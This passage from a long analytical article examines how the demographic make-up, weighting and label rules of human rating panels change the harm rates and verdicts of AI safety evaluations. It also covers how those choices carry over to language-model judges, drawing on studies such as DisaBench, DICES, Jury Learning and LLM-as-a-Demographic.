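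*Fairness and Bias in Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2023) also uses equalized odds, which compares error rates across groups. Suppose a panel catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, whichever group they are about. With the true rates above, it flags 13.5% of answers about southerners and 6.7% of those about northerners. The panel meets equalized odds exactly but still has a parity gap of 6.8 points. Checking equalized odds requires true labels, so an evaluator would need at least a sample of items labeled by a trusted source.

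There is therefore a strong case against forcing rates to be equal across groups when measuring a model's harm rate. It is more reasonable to calculate the gap, look at the items that produce it, and correct the ratings only where there is evidence of a double standard. One way to find such evidence is to show raters pairs of answers that are identical except for the group they mention.

### Harm rates by type of disability

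*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a benchmark from Microsoft, reports a large gap in harm rates that may well be real. Three language models each answered 175 prompts about disability, giving 525 responses. One prompt asks how a blind person can cook an egg, and a harmful response might advise touching the hot pan. Four raters with personal experience of disability took part, and two of them judged each response.

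The two raters disagreed on 143 responses (27.2%). A fifth rater settled these cases, calling 57 harmful and 86 safe. Kim and colleagues report harm rates with and without the disputed responses.

| Responses | Only those on which both raters agreed | All, after adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 17.5% | 23.6% |
| Prompts about vision | 38.2% | 37.3% |
| Prompts about neurodiversity and learning | 12.8% | 17.5% |
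| Gap between vision and neurodiversity and learning | 25.4 points | 19.8 points |

Leaving out disputed responses makes the gap look wider, probably because the fifth rater called 40% of them harmful. That is close to the rate for vision but far above the rate for neurodiversity and learning, so including them barely changed the vision rate and raised the other. If both types of prompt had the same share of disputed responses, and 40% of those were called harmful in each, the gap would have narrowed to 18.5 points, close to the reported figure.

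The rule for counting disputed responses affects the overall harm rate even more. Both raters called about 67 of the 525 responses harmful. Counting only those gives a harm rate of 12.8%, and counting every response that at least one rater called harmful gives 40.0%. The average harm rate, which counts each disputed response as half harmful, is 26.4%.

The adjudicated figures also depend on one person, who had tested AI systems for failures but had no personal experience of disability. Kim and colleagues found that this person flagged fewer subtle harms than raters whose own experience matched the harm. Raters agreed least about pity, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.09. Each rater gave the highest harm scores to types of prompt connected with their own disability. No one on the research team had personal experience of being deaf or hard of hearing, so the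 30.0% rate for hearing and speech may be too low.

Each model had a higher harm rate on prompts about vision than on prompts about neurodiversity; for Llama 4 Maverick, the rates were 47% and 25%. But the prompts differed between disabilities, so some of the gap may come from harder questions about vision, and Kim and colleagues warn that several results rest on small numbers. To compare how models treat different groups, an evaluator would need prompts of similar difficulty for each group. Combining the two rates would still hide a useful warning about advice to blind users.

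### Predicting the targeted group's opinion

A panel may include few people from the group a statement targets. In the data for *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024), for example, young adults made up 63% of the raters but only 27% of the targets of hate. Fleisig and colleagues (2023) propose predicting how members of the targeted group would rate a statement, arguing that they are the most affected and usually have the most relevant experience.

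Their system has two parts, both based on language models:

1. One model reads the statement and names the group or groups it might harm.
2. The other predicts how offensive a particular rater would find the statement, from 0 to 4. It receives the text along with a short description of the rater's demographics, use of social media and views on toxic content.

The system then predicts ratings for raters in the targeted group. If most of the panel rates a statement harmless but the system predicts high harm ratings from the targeted group, an evaluator can send the statement to human reviewers or collect more ratings. With a mostly White panel, the system might catch a case like the "lynching tree" conversation.

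Fleisig and colleagues trained the second model on 97,620 comments with five ratings each and tested it on 5,000 others. The full system's typical error in predicting the average rating by members of the targeted group was 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model that saw only the text. The 0.59-point error is still larger than the 0.39-point difference between Black and White raters' mean scores in DIVE. Some of the error is unavoidable because often only one or two of a comment's five raters belong to the targeted group, which makes their average noisy.

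The system can also misidentify the groups a comment targets. On 100 comments that the researchers labeled by hand, the first model named exactly the right groups 58% of the time and was at least partly right 81% of the time. The error of 0.59 does not fully reflect these mistakes, because the test compared predictions with the ratings of whichever group the system had named. The system could therefore name the wrong group and still have a low error if it predicted that group's ratings accurately, even though the prediction would be no help.

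The predictions were also much worse for some raters than for others, with a typical error for a single rating below 0.66 points for Native American raters but above 1.24 for transgender raters. Transgender raters may be the people an evaluator most needs to hear from when a statement is about them. A model given only a rater's race, use of social media and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem did as well as one given full demographics. Adding only race to the text did not improve the predictions.

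Using the targeted group's opinion changes the weights from item to item, and it can open a parity gap as well as close one. Suppose outsiders flag 20% of posts about each of two groups, while members of the first group flag 35% of posts about their own group and members of the second flag 25%. Switching from outsiders' ratings to members' ratings then increases the gap from zero to 10 percentage points. It is also unclear whose ratings to use for a statement that sets two groups against each other, or for a harmful one that targets nobody in particular.

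Fleisig and colleagues train the system to predict both the targeted group's average rating and the disagreement within the group, so that the group does not appear to have a single opinion. They recommend using the predictions to decide where to collect more ratings from a community, but warn against using them to replace its members.

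## Which population the weights should represent

When choosing a target population, an evaluator could give most of the weight to the group that an item targets, weight every group equally, follow the census, or match the people who use the system. The table applies all four options to the DICES-350 ratings of one item, the "lynching tree" conversation.

| Target population | Raters calling the conversation unsafe | Verdict | Average harm rate over all 350 |
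|---|---|---|---|
| Five racial groups with equal weight | 59.7% | unsafe | 33.9% |
| Census-like mix: 60% White, 13% Black, 6% Asian, 21% other | 48.0% | safe | 31.1% |
| Users of an imaginary product: 75% White, 10% Black, 5% Asian, 10% other | 43.6% | safe | 30.3% |
| People most exposed to the harm: Black raters only | 69.6% | unsafe | depends on whom each conversation targets |

The census-like mix roughly matches the United States population. Where the published results give no separate rate for a group, the table uses a pooled rate. The second verdict is fragile, because one more "unsafe" rating among the 25 White raters would raise the weighted rate from 48.0% to 50.4%.

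The proof that weighted majority voting is unbiased applies equally to every row. If the raters are typical of their groups, 59.7% is an unbiased estimate for the first target and 48.0% for the second. The proof takes the target shares as given, so it can't be used to rank one target above another. Similarly, Yu and colleagues call safety benchmarks normative because these benchmarks involve judging a system's potential for harm, whereas capability benchmarks describe how well it performs. Facts can still inform the choice of target. For example, a survey can show who uses a chatbot, but not whether users should count for more than the people the chatbot talks about.

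### Equal weights and census shares

Giving each group equal weight prevents a large group from outvoting a small one. This suits an evaluator who wants to know whether a system is acceptable to each community, since a community's size has little to do with how badly an output can hurt its members.

Under equal group weights, the harm rate depends on how the evaluator defines the groups. Merging everyone except White raters into one group, for example, lowers the DICES-350 harm rate from 33.9% to 32.0%. Splitting a group in two doubles its weight relative to the other groups, and the evaluator can't tell from the ratings where to stop splitting. Equal group weights also give individuals unequal influence. If 60% of the population is White and 6% is Asian, each Asian person counts ten times as much as each White person.

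A defender of giving small groups extra weight can answer that every weighting scheme needs groups, and that an evaluator who defines them before seeing any ratings cannot choose the division that gives the best score. This addresses manipulation, but individuals still have unequal influence, which a defender has to accept to protect small groups.

Weighting by census shares treats individuals equally. A company can't adjust the shares to improve its result because they come from outside the company, and evaluators who use the same census can compare their figures. HUMAINE, for example, uses census weights to compare models.

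Weighting a panel to match the census gives a small group little influence, even over content that targets it. Chen and Lee's census-matched panels, for example, protected lesbian, gay and bisexual users less than other users. One could reply that a census-weighted harm rate is meant only to describe what the public thinks, and that a developer can report the public's view and still act on a minority's. That holds if people read the rate that way, but not if a company treats everything below a certain rate as safe to release.

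An evaluator also has to choose which census to weight by. India has about four times as many people as the United States, so weighting DICES-990 by the two countries' combined population would give Indian raters about 80% of the total weight. Verdicts would then mostly follow the Indian raters, who objected to many conversations that the Americans accepted.

### Users and the people exposed to harm

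The case for weighting ratings by a system's actual users is that they receive its outputs. There is little reason to weight ratings of a tutoring program for teenagers in one country to match the world's adults. In *Responsible Language Model Design for Complex Populations*, Fleisig (2026) sets the similar design aim of building models that work reliably and fairly for the broad range of people who use them.

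Weighting by user share can hide harm that a system has already done, however, because people who find it offensive may leave. Suppose half the users are women, who call 40% of outputs unsafe, and half are men, who call 30% unsafe. The user-weighted harm rate is 35%. If half of the women stop using the system, the rate falls to 33.3%, although the outputs are the same. Weighting by user share also leaves out people who never use the system but appear in its outputs.

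Evaluators can solve part of this problem by counting former users, or by keeping the shares from when the product launched. They would still have to decide whether someone who sends a hundred messages a day counts once or a hundred times. The choice of items matters too, because even a panel that matches the users perfectly will misjudge their experience if it rates outputs they rarely see. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real use. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate, which occur in 0.05% and 0.14% of real conversations. Multiplying the shares it answered, 2.2% and 4.9%, by those frequencies gives about 0.001% and 0.007%, a sixfold difference that refusal rates alone don't show.

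The fourth target gives most of the weight to the people exposed to the harm, because they suffer it and often recognize it sooner than others do. The targeted-group model of Fleisig and colleagues is based on this argument.

Weighting a panel toward members of the targeted group may not raise the measured harm rate. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares toxicity ratings from members of a targeted group with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than insiders did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. Outsiders may miss some insults and may also object to language that a community uses about itself.

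A harder problem is that an evaluator must decide what the harm is before deciding who is exposed to it. Advice on making a weapon could hurt anyone, and a joke about one religion may also spread contempt for another. The best answer is to weight the panel to represent the exposed population only for items that clearly concern an identifiable group, and to use a general panel for the rest. Someone outside the panel still has to settle disputed cases.

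### Stating the jury's make-up

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers of classifiers, such as those that detect toxic comments, declare whose judgments the classifier should represent. The developer specifies the make-up of a jury, for example six women and six men, or four Black jurors and eight others. A classifier trained on majority votes also has a jury, in effect, made up of whoever happened to label the data.

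Gordon and colleagues tested the method on the 107,620 comments rated for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4. Each comment had about five raters, far too few to fill most juries, so the method predicts the missing votes:

1. A language model turns the comment into numbers that represent its content.
2. A recommender system, of the kind that predicts how a viewer will rate a film, combines these numbers with what it has learned about each rater and the rater's groups. It predicts the score that each person in the dataset would give.
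3. The program draws people at random to fill the specified seats and averages their predicted scores.
4. It repeats the draw 100 times and takes the median of the 100 averages. A result of 1 or more means "toxic".

Over many draws, the averages centre on the groups' mean predicted scores, weighted by each group's share of seats. Jury learning therefore works much like data splitting, but with predicted ratings instead of real ones.

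The jury's makeup can also change with the topic. In one example, six jurors are permanent and the other six are women if the comment is about sexual harassment, or Black jurors if it is about racial justice. The program can search for the smallest change in the jury's makeup that would reverse a verdict, so users can check whether a disputed choice of target population matters for a particular item.

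Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of Discord and Reddit communities to fill twelve jury seats by race, gender and politics, and analyzed 16 of the resulting juries. The dataset's raters were 74% White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people, so only about a quarter of the seats went to White jurors. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten prioritized the groups targeted in the sample comments. The moderators thus combined two of the four targets, and their juries differed greatly from both the census and the pool of raters.

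On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions. Raters had disagreed more about the reversed comments (46.4% of pairs of ratings differed) than about the others (37.2%). The 13.6% includes changes in both directions, so the share of comments classified as toxic may have changed much less.

It also overstates the effect of juror choice. The juries and the standard classifier used different prediction models, so their predictions would sometimes differ even for the same jury. When both predicted the average rating of ten actual raters, with no change in the mix of raters, the typical error was 0.27 points for jury learning and 0.41 for the standard classifier. A fairer test would run jury learning twice, once with the moderators' juries and once with the dataset's own mix.

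Relying on predicted votes is a larger weakness for measuring harm. Predictions of one person's rating were typically off by 0.61 points, on a scale where one point separates "non-toxic" from "slightly toxic". Averaging over jurors and repeating the draw reduces the effect of unrelated errors but, as Gordon and colleagues acknowledge, does much less to reduce errors that many jurors share. If the model underestimates how much a phrase offends Black raters, every simulated jury with Black jurors will repeat the mistake. However, the model's accuracy was similar across groups, with errors of 0.62 points for Asian raters and 0.65 for Black raters, compared with 0.83 and 1.12 for the standard classifier.

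A jury can be unfair even when its composition is declared. Gordon and colleagues warn that a developer could exclude a relevant group or choose racist jurors, and that a platform might blame an unpopular decision on its jury. They recommend publishing the composition so that outsiders can challenge it. An evaluator could publish the composition and recruit real people to fill the seats instead of predicting their votes.

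### Weighting raters by their attitudes

Another approach gives raters more weight for what they think or have experienced. Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2026), in *Annotator Positionality as Signal*, applied it to 2,120 sentences that people had labelled as ableist or not ableist towards autistic people. Nine raters took three tests: a questionnaire on autistic traits, one on acceptance of autistic people, and a reaction-time test meant to detect implicit bias. Rizvi and colleagues converted each score to a scale from 0 to 1, with less implicit bias counting as higher, and calculated

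trust score = average of the three scaled scores

weight = rater's trust score / average trust score of the rater's team

A sentence counts as ableist if the weighted share of "ableist" labels is above half.

Rizvi and colleagues' weights deliberately favour certain views and experiences, so the result estimates what people close to the autistic community would say. An evaluator who uses these weights has chosen a version of the fourth target. Mercer and colleagues, by contrast, added political attitudes to survey weights so that volunteers matched the population's mix of views.

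The weights could do little to change verdicts because they ranged only from 0.881 to 1.168. In a team of three, two raters at the minimum weight total 1.76 and outvote one at the maximum. Even with seven raters, four at the minimum (3.52) narrowly outvote three at the maximum (3.50). A majority could lose only if all nine people rated the same sentence and split five to four. Otherwise the weights matter only for ties, so most of the verdicts that changed were probably ties before weighting.

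Rizvi and colleagues measured the effect by how well language models agreed with the labels, instead of counting changed verdicts. They had eight models classify the sentences under seven kinds of prompt, and compared the answers with the weighted labels and the majority vote. Agreement (Cohen's kappa) was lower with the weighted labels in 84% of the 56 combinations of model and prompt, but only by 0.012 on average. The ranking of models and prompts hardly changed. Rizvi and colleagues call the weighted labels a stricter standard, and models do score slightly worse against them, but lower agreement does not by itself mean that more sentences are ableist under the weighted labels.

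Whether weighting raised or lowered agreement with the models depended on the test used. In a smaller comparison, weighting by the implicit-bias test alone lowered agreement. Weighting by declared acceptance alone raised it by 0.006, because the more accepting raters tended to call fewer sentences ableist. Weighting by autistic traits alone made no significant difference. An evaluator who wants to favour "less biased" raters therefore has to decide which kind of bias matters.

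One rater, whom the tests placed in the high-bias group, gave 99.3% of items a label other than neutral, compared with 28% to 44% for the other raters, and agreed with them hardly more often than chance would predict. Such a rater may not be reading the sentences. A weight of 0.881 would leave most of that rater's influence in place, so checking for repetitive answers would help more than testing attitudes.

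The results are limited because the study had only nine raters, most of them students in computing programs and only three of them autistic. The study still offers a good reason to include autistic people. Language models flagged words such as "aspie", which some autistic people use about themselves, in 68% of the cases where raters with many autistic traits did not.

### How much demographics explain

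Three of the four targets usually rely on demographic groups, and critics object that race, age and gender predict too little about how a person rates. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best evidence for this in *Beyond Demographics*. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict individual ratings in five datasets with 2,614 raters in total. One was DICES-350, and the others covered offensiveness, politeness, intimacy and sentiment. The model received the text alone, the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, or the text with a number identifying the rater.

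When the model had already seen other ratings by the same people, demographics improved its predictions somewhat. The identifying number improved them much more, and adding demographics to it didn't substantially improve them further. For people the model had never seen, demographics were almost useless.

Orlikowski and colleagues explain the contrast by noting that the gains came mainly from raters whose combination of attributes was unique in the data. If a panel has only one Latina over 60 with a doctorate, those attributes identify her as surely as an ID number would. For raters with common combinations, demographics brought no consistent improvement.

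Gordon and colleagues' results also suggest that individual differences matter more than group differences, but they give groups a larger role. A model with no information about the raters had a typical error of 0.90 points. Adding the raters' groups reduced it to 0.81, and adding their individual identities reduced it to 0.61, so groups accounted for about a third of the improvement. The groups went beyond basic demographics to include politics, parenthood and the importance of religion. Some of the gain from group information may have come from the model identifying individuals by their attributes, although the dataset had 17,280 raters and few of them can have had a unique combination.

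The importance of demographics also depends on the dataset. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) finds a strong demographic signal in the same toxicity ratings, especially for age, and a weak one in DICES-350. Saakyan and colleagues measured how much the differences in raters' personal strictness shrink when a model includes their demographic group. In D3, the large set of posts rated for offensiveness, the differences shrank by only about 0.8%, possibly because the data did not record ethnicity. Demographics still improved the model's fit significantly in most of the datasets they studied.

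Raters' attitudes often predict their ratings better than demographics do. Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, guessed raters' demographics from their other survey answers. These guesses predicted ratings about as well as the true demographics did, which suggests that the survey answers already contained most of the useful information. In *Who and What?* (2026), only two rater characteristics predicted toxicity ratings in all three splits of the data: how comfortable the rater was with seeing the comment, and how strongly they thought it should be removed.

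Those two attitudes would make poor weights because they are nearly the same judgement as the toxicity rating. No census records how many people would want a given comment removed, and an evaluator who already had that information would have little need for a panel. More general attitudes, such as whether toxic content online is a serious problem, are better candidates. An evaluator could ask about them in a population survey and weight the panel to match the results.

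### When small effects still matter

Defenders of demographic weighting can reply that predicting individuals and estimating an average are different tasks. If 39% of one group and 29% of another would call a conversation unsafe, the best single guess for a member of either group is "safe", so knowing the group does not improve the guess. But the panel's average still depends on the share of raters from each group. Orlikowski and colleagues scored their models on such single guesses, so their results do not rule out a gap of this size.

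For two groups, the share of variance in single ratings that group membership explains is

variance explained = s × (1 − s) × gap² / (r × (1 − r))

where s is one group's share of the panel, r is the panel's average harm rate, and the gap is the difference between the two group rates. The table solves for the gap when the smaller group is 10% of the panel and the overall rate is one third.

| Variance explained | Gap between the groups | Change in the average harm rate if the smaller group gets half the weight |
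|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 15.7 points | 6.3 points |
| 5% | 35.1 points | 14.1 points |

The smaller one group is, the wider the gap between groups can be for a given share of variance. Ali and colleagues' ratings show that two groups can differ even when members of each group disagree among themselves. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was only 0.38 among both women and men, but men rated the responses "18% less toxic" than women did. That figure comes from a model of ordered ratings, so it probably refers to odds. If so, it would lower a harm rate of 33% to about 29%.

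The reply holds only if the weights change the panel's mix of raters enough. If the panel is already close to its target population, weighting will barely change the measured harm rate, however much the rater groups disagree. The panel must also be large, because on a small one, chance differences between individual raters hide a shift of a few points.

The evaluator must also know that the gap is real. With 90 raters from one group and 10 from the other, and a standard deviation of 25 points between raters in each group, the standard error of the gap is 8.3 points, so the evaluator could not distinguish a true gap of 5 points from chance. The panel would need about 1,100 raters in the same proportions for that gap to be twice its standard error. Most safety panels are much smaller, so for them the objection to demographic weighting is strong in practice, even though the mathematical reply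 is correct.

Finally, the difference between groups has to hold among people who were not on the panel. It may not, since Orlikowski and colleagues failed to predict the ratings of unseen raters. If a few unusual people produced the difference, giving their group more weight will only increase the influence of their personal views.

### Training a model on one group's ratings

The choice of raters also matters when developers use ratings to train a model. Ali and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from their 1,095 raters in the United States and Germany, who judged responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models on different versions of the ratings and compared the models' responses. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, whereas reweighting an evaluation panel changes only the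 harm rate reported for the same behaviour.

In the first experiment, each model was trained on ratings from one group, with equal numbers of ratings from the groups being compared. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberal participants' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservative participants' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Conservative and Black participants had judged the original responses more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants had, so training on their ratings probably changed the models less.

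Stricter raters can therefore have opposite effects in evaluation and training. Women's higher toxicity ratings would raise the measured harm rate in an evaluation, but training on those ratings made the models less toxic.

The handling of disagreement made a larger difference than the raters' gender:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity compared with no fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
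| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping all ratings reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. The larger number of training examples can't be the main reason, because averaging worked nearly as well and, like majority voting, leaves only one rating per response. Having too few examples may well explain the poor result for full agreement, since raters agreed completely on only about 15% of the 1,761 responses, or roughly 260.

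The drop in toxicity also varied with the rating scale. It was 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. The two-point version had less data because it left out neutral answers, so the number of points may not account for the whole difference.

These results do not show that soft labels or five-point scales measure harm more accurately. Ali and colleagues tested whether they improve a model when used in training, but not whether they bring evaluation results closer to the judgement of the target population. They also used GPT-4o-mini, a language model, rather than a human panel to score the new responses for toxicity and emotional awareness, after a check in which it agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

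## How panel choices carry over to automated judges

Language models now do much of the rating in safety evaluations, because they can score thousands of responses faster and more cheaply than people can. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. Evaluators often tune a judge on human ratings or check it against them, so the make-up of the human panel can affect harm rates even for items that no person has rated. The process has four steps:

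1. A panel rates a sample of items.
2. The evaluator combines the ratings into one label per item.
3. The evaluator tunes a judge to reproduce the labels, or compares several judges and keeps the one that agrees with the labels most often.
4. The judge rates the remaining items, and the evaluator reports the share it labels unsafe.

For AILuminate, MLCommons used the majority label of three raters in the second step. If weighting the panel raises the share of unsafe votes on many items from just under half to just over half, their labels change from safe to unsafe. A judge tuned on the weighted labels will tend to flag these items, which a judge tuned on the unweighted labels will tend to pass. Either judge can agree perfectly with the labels it was tuned on, so high agreement does not show that the panel was balanced.

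The imbalance is also harder to correct once the judge has been tuned or chosen. A human panel's ratings can be reweighted by group, but an ordinary judge gives only one answer per item, so the evaluator has to weight the human ratings beforehand.

### What three benchmarks disclose

To see whose judgement a harm rate represents, readers need to know who the raters were, how their ratings were turned into labels, and which automated judges, if any, were used. Microsoft's DisaBench describes its human raters' experience of disability and reports harm rates with and without disputed responses.

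Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, used three language models to judge how eleven models answered 901 socially sensitive prompts. They name the judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) and publish the rule for combining their scores, which run from 0 to 1:

combined score = 0.2 × ln(average of e^(score / 0.2))

If two judges give a response 0 and the third gives it 1, the combined score is 0.78, compared with 0.33 for a plain average and 0 for a majority vote. One severe judge therefore has much more influence than it would under either of those methods. Two of the judges were also among the eleven models under test, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the lowest harm score. The judges did not receive the models' names, but a judge might still rate answers like its own more favorably. Abhishek and colleagues state that the scores depend on the choice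 of judges and do not estimate real-world harm rates.

In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) had three language models score the safety of prompts, most of them from DICES, each paired with a demographic description. They collected no human ratings. GPT-4o had the highest reliability (0.87) and the lowest sensitivity to the descriptions (0.119), and the researchers conclude that this kind of evaluation can be demographically robust. But people in different groups rate DICES conversations differently, so a judge that hardly responds to demographic descriptions may be missing real disagreement. High reliability does not rule this out, because a judge can be consistent without matching the ratings of any group of people.

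### Whose ratings judges match

A judge that has had no exposure to an evaluator's panel can still favour some groups' views. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared 23 openly downloadable language models with 971 human raters. The raters had scored 7,210 English texts on five-point scales: tweets for intimacy, Reddit comments for offensiveness and workplace emails for politeness. For each text, the researchers compared the probabilities a model assigned to the five answers with the spread of answers from each demographic group.

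Their measure counts how much probability has to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one set of answers into the other:

similarity = 1 − (total movement in steps / 4)

In one example, four men rated a comment 2, 2, 3 and 3, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, but the similarity between their ratings is only 0.75. An automated judge that matched the average could still misrepresent both groups.

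When the prompt contained no demographic information, the models matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters, and college-educated raters better than those with less education. They matched men and women about equally. The gap between White and Black raters averaged 0.089 for base models, trained only to continue text, and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models, trained further to follow requests. Evaluators normally use instruction-tuned models as judges. A gap of 0.047 is equivalent to moving about 19% of the probability by one step.

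Part of this gap arises because the offensiveness data have only about eight ratings per comment. A small group often contributes just one or two of them, and a judge's probability distribution can't closely match a single rating. When Occhipinti and colleagues equalized the number of ratings, the gaps shrank, but the order of the groups stayed the same for instruction-tuned models.

The researchers then told the models to answer as a member of a particular group. This improved base models' match with every group. For instruction-tuned models, it improved the match with White raters and men but worsened it with Black raters, Asian raters and women. The losses were largest for offensiveness, the task closest to harm, at 0.074 for Black raters, 0.035 for Asian raters and for women, and 0.087 for Black women. The pattern does not follow minority status exactly, since the match improved for raters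 with a high-school education and worsened for those with graduate degrees.

The next table shows why the prompts failed on offensiveness. For each group, it compares the real difference from the average rating with the change the prompt produced in instruction-tuned models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Real difference from the average rating | Change in the judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
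| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |

The prompts exaggerated the real differences for Black and White raters by about half, and created a difference for women that hardly exists in the data. Whether a prompt brings a judge closer to a group's ratings also depends on where the judge starts. A judge that rates comments 0.10 higher than the average person is only 0.048 above Black raters' average, but the prompt for Black raters widens that gap to 0.128. On politeness, the models' ratings started too low, so upward shifts brought them closer to people's, even though fewer than half of the prompts moved the ratings in the direction of the group's real difference.

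Occhipinti and colleagues left out DICES because its answer scale and age groups did not fit their design, so they did not test safety ratings. Their largest model has 70 billion parameters, and the strongest current judges may behave differently. But an earlier comparison, *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024), also found GPT-4o and Claude closer to White raters than to Black raters. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) studied content moderation across world regions and found that, on three of its four datasets, language models were furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. On the fourth, the result varied by model.

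*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* reports more reassuring results from four datasets and three language models. The models' agreement with people differed only slightly by demographic group and depended far more on the difficulty of the item. However, as with human raters, a small effect on individual ratings can shift an average harm rate.

### How the label rule changes which judge looks best

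Automated judges also disagree. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, five language models labeled responses about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe, and each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the responses. Two such judges could produce harm rates up to 20 percentage points apart, or the same rate if their differences cancelled out. Evaluators therefore have to choose a judge, and they usually base that choice on human labels.

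Suppose a panel rates four items, and the shares of raters who call them unsafe are 90%, 65%, 55% and 10%. Judge X flags the first three items, judge Y the first two and judge Z only the first.

| Share needed for an "unsafe" label | Judge X agrees on | Judge Y agrees on | Judge Z agrees on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 60% | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 70% | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

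The judge that best matches the panel would report a harm rate of 75%, 50% or 25%, depending on the cut-off. Reweighting the panel can also change which judge matches best, and therefore the reported harm rate. If new weights lowered the third item's unsafe share from 55% to 45%, judge Y would replace judge X at a cut-off of 50%.

Guerdan and colleagues separate two measures that evaluators often treat as the same. Decision consistency is the share of items on which the judge and the human population reach the same verdict. Estimation bias is the judge's harm rate minus the human one. If people find 5% of items unsafe, and a judge flags all of those plus another 5% of the total by mistake, its consistency is 95% but its harm rate is twice the human rate. A judge with more errors could have no bias if the number of unsafe items it misses equals the number of safe items it flags. Bias matters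 more for measuring a harm rate, while consistency matters more for a filter that blocks individual responses.

Both measures depend on the target population and on whether raters must choose a single answer. Suppose people who find both "yes" and "no" reasonable usually choose "no", and a judge usually chooses "yes". The judge will look inaccurate, even though it may accept the same answers as the people. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking both the people and the judge for every answer they find reasonable and comparing those sets.

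The published version of this work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), covers 11 rating tasks and nine language models. The usual method, which selects a judge by its agreement with forced answers, chose one that performed up to 31% worse than the judge selected by their method. That is the largest difference they found, so the difference will often be smaller. Their model also assumes that all raters make mistakes at the same rate and resolve doubtful cases in the same way. If one demographic group says "no" more often when in doubt, an evaluator would have to measure that separately.

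### Judges that model groups

Researchers can train a model to predict how different people would rate an item, as Jury Learning does, instead of training a judge on one combined label. The evaluator can then choose how to weight the predicted ratings. *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) presents such a model for toxicity. The model needs only each rater's group, not an individual profile, and allows different group weights for different tasks.

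*Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2026) presents DiADEM, a model that predicts individual ratings from the text and the rater's demographics. It learns how much each attribute, such as race or age, helps to predict disagreement. These values are not population weights, so a high value for race does not mean that any racial group should count for more. Training penalizes the model for errors in predicting how much people disagree about an item.

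On DICES, DiADEM's predicted disagreement correlated at 0.75 with the real disagreement, and race and age were the most useful attributes. DiADEM did better than prompted language models, which failed to reproduce the pattern of disagreement even when they reasoned step by step. Shetty and colleagues report that it predicted 73.4% of individual ratings correctly. Always predicting "safe" would be right for about 60% of the ratings in DICES-350.

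However, a model could correctly predict how much raters disagree and still confuse a mostly acceptable response with a mostly unacceptable one. Raters disagree as much about a response that 30% of them call unsafe as about one that 70% call unsafe. An evaluator who wants a harm rate should therefore also check the predicted unsafe share for each group.

The annotator policy models in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* are meant to show why people disagree. A language model first lists features of each conversation, such as a false factual claim or a chatbot changing the subject. An algorithm then finds combinations of features that predict a rater's or a group's "unsafe" labels. If none of these combinations is present, the policy model predicts "safe".

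The method showed that some DICES-350 raters had called conversations unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. A judge tuned on those ratings could learn to penalize good replies to bad requests, and no demographic weighting would fix that. Other raters objected when the chatbot dodged a harmful remark instead of challenging it, or asked a friendly follow-up question. The instructions were unclear about whether such replies were safe, so a developer could settle these cases by clarifying the instructions.

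Some rules differed between groups. When a user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot replied kindly and changed the subject, millennials tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Such rules can be based on very few conversations. The analysis also included the raters whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed for poor quality, so some rules may reflect careless answers.

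The method is too inaccurate to replace a panel. In tests, the rules reproduced 71% to 83% of the five language models' labels but flagged only 47% to 78% of the responses those models labeled unsafe.

### Replacing missing human ratings

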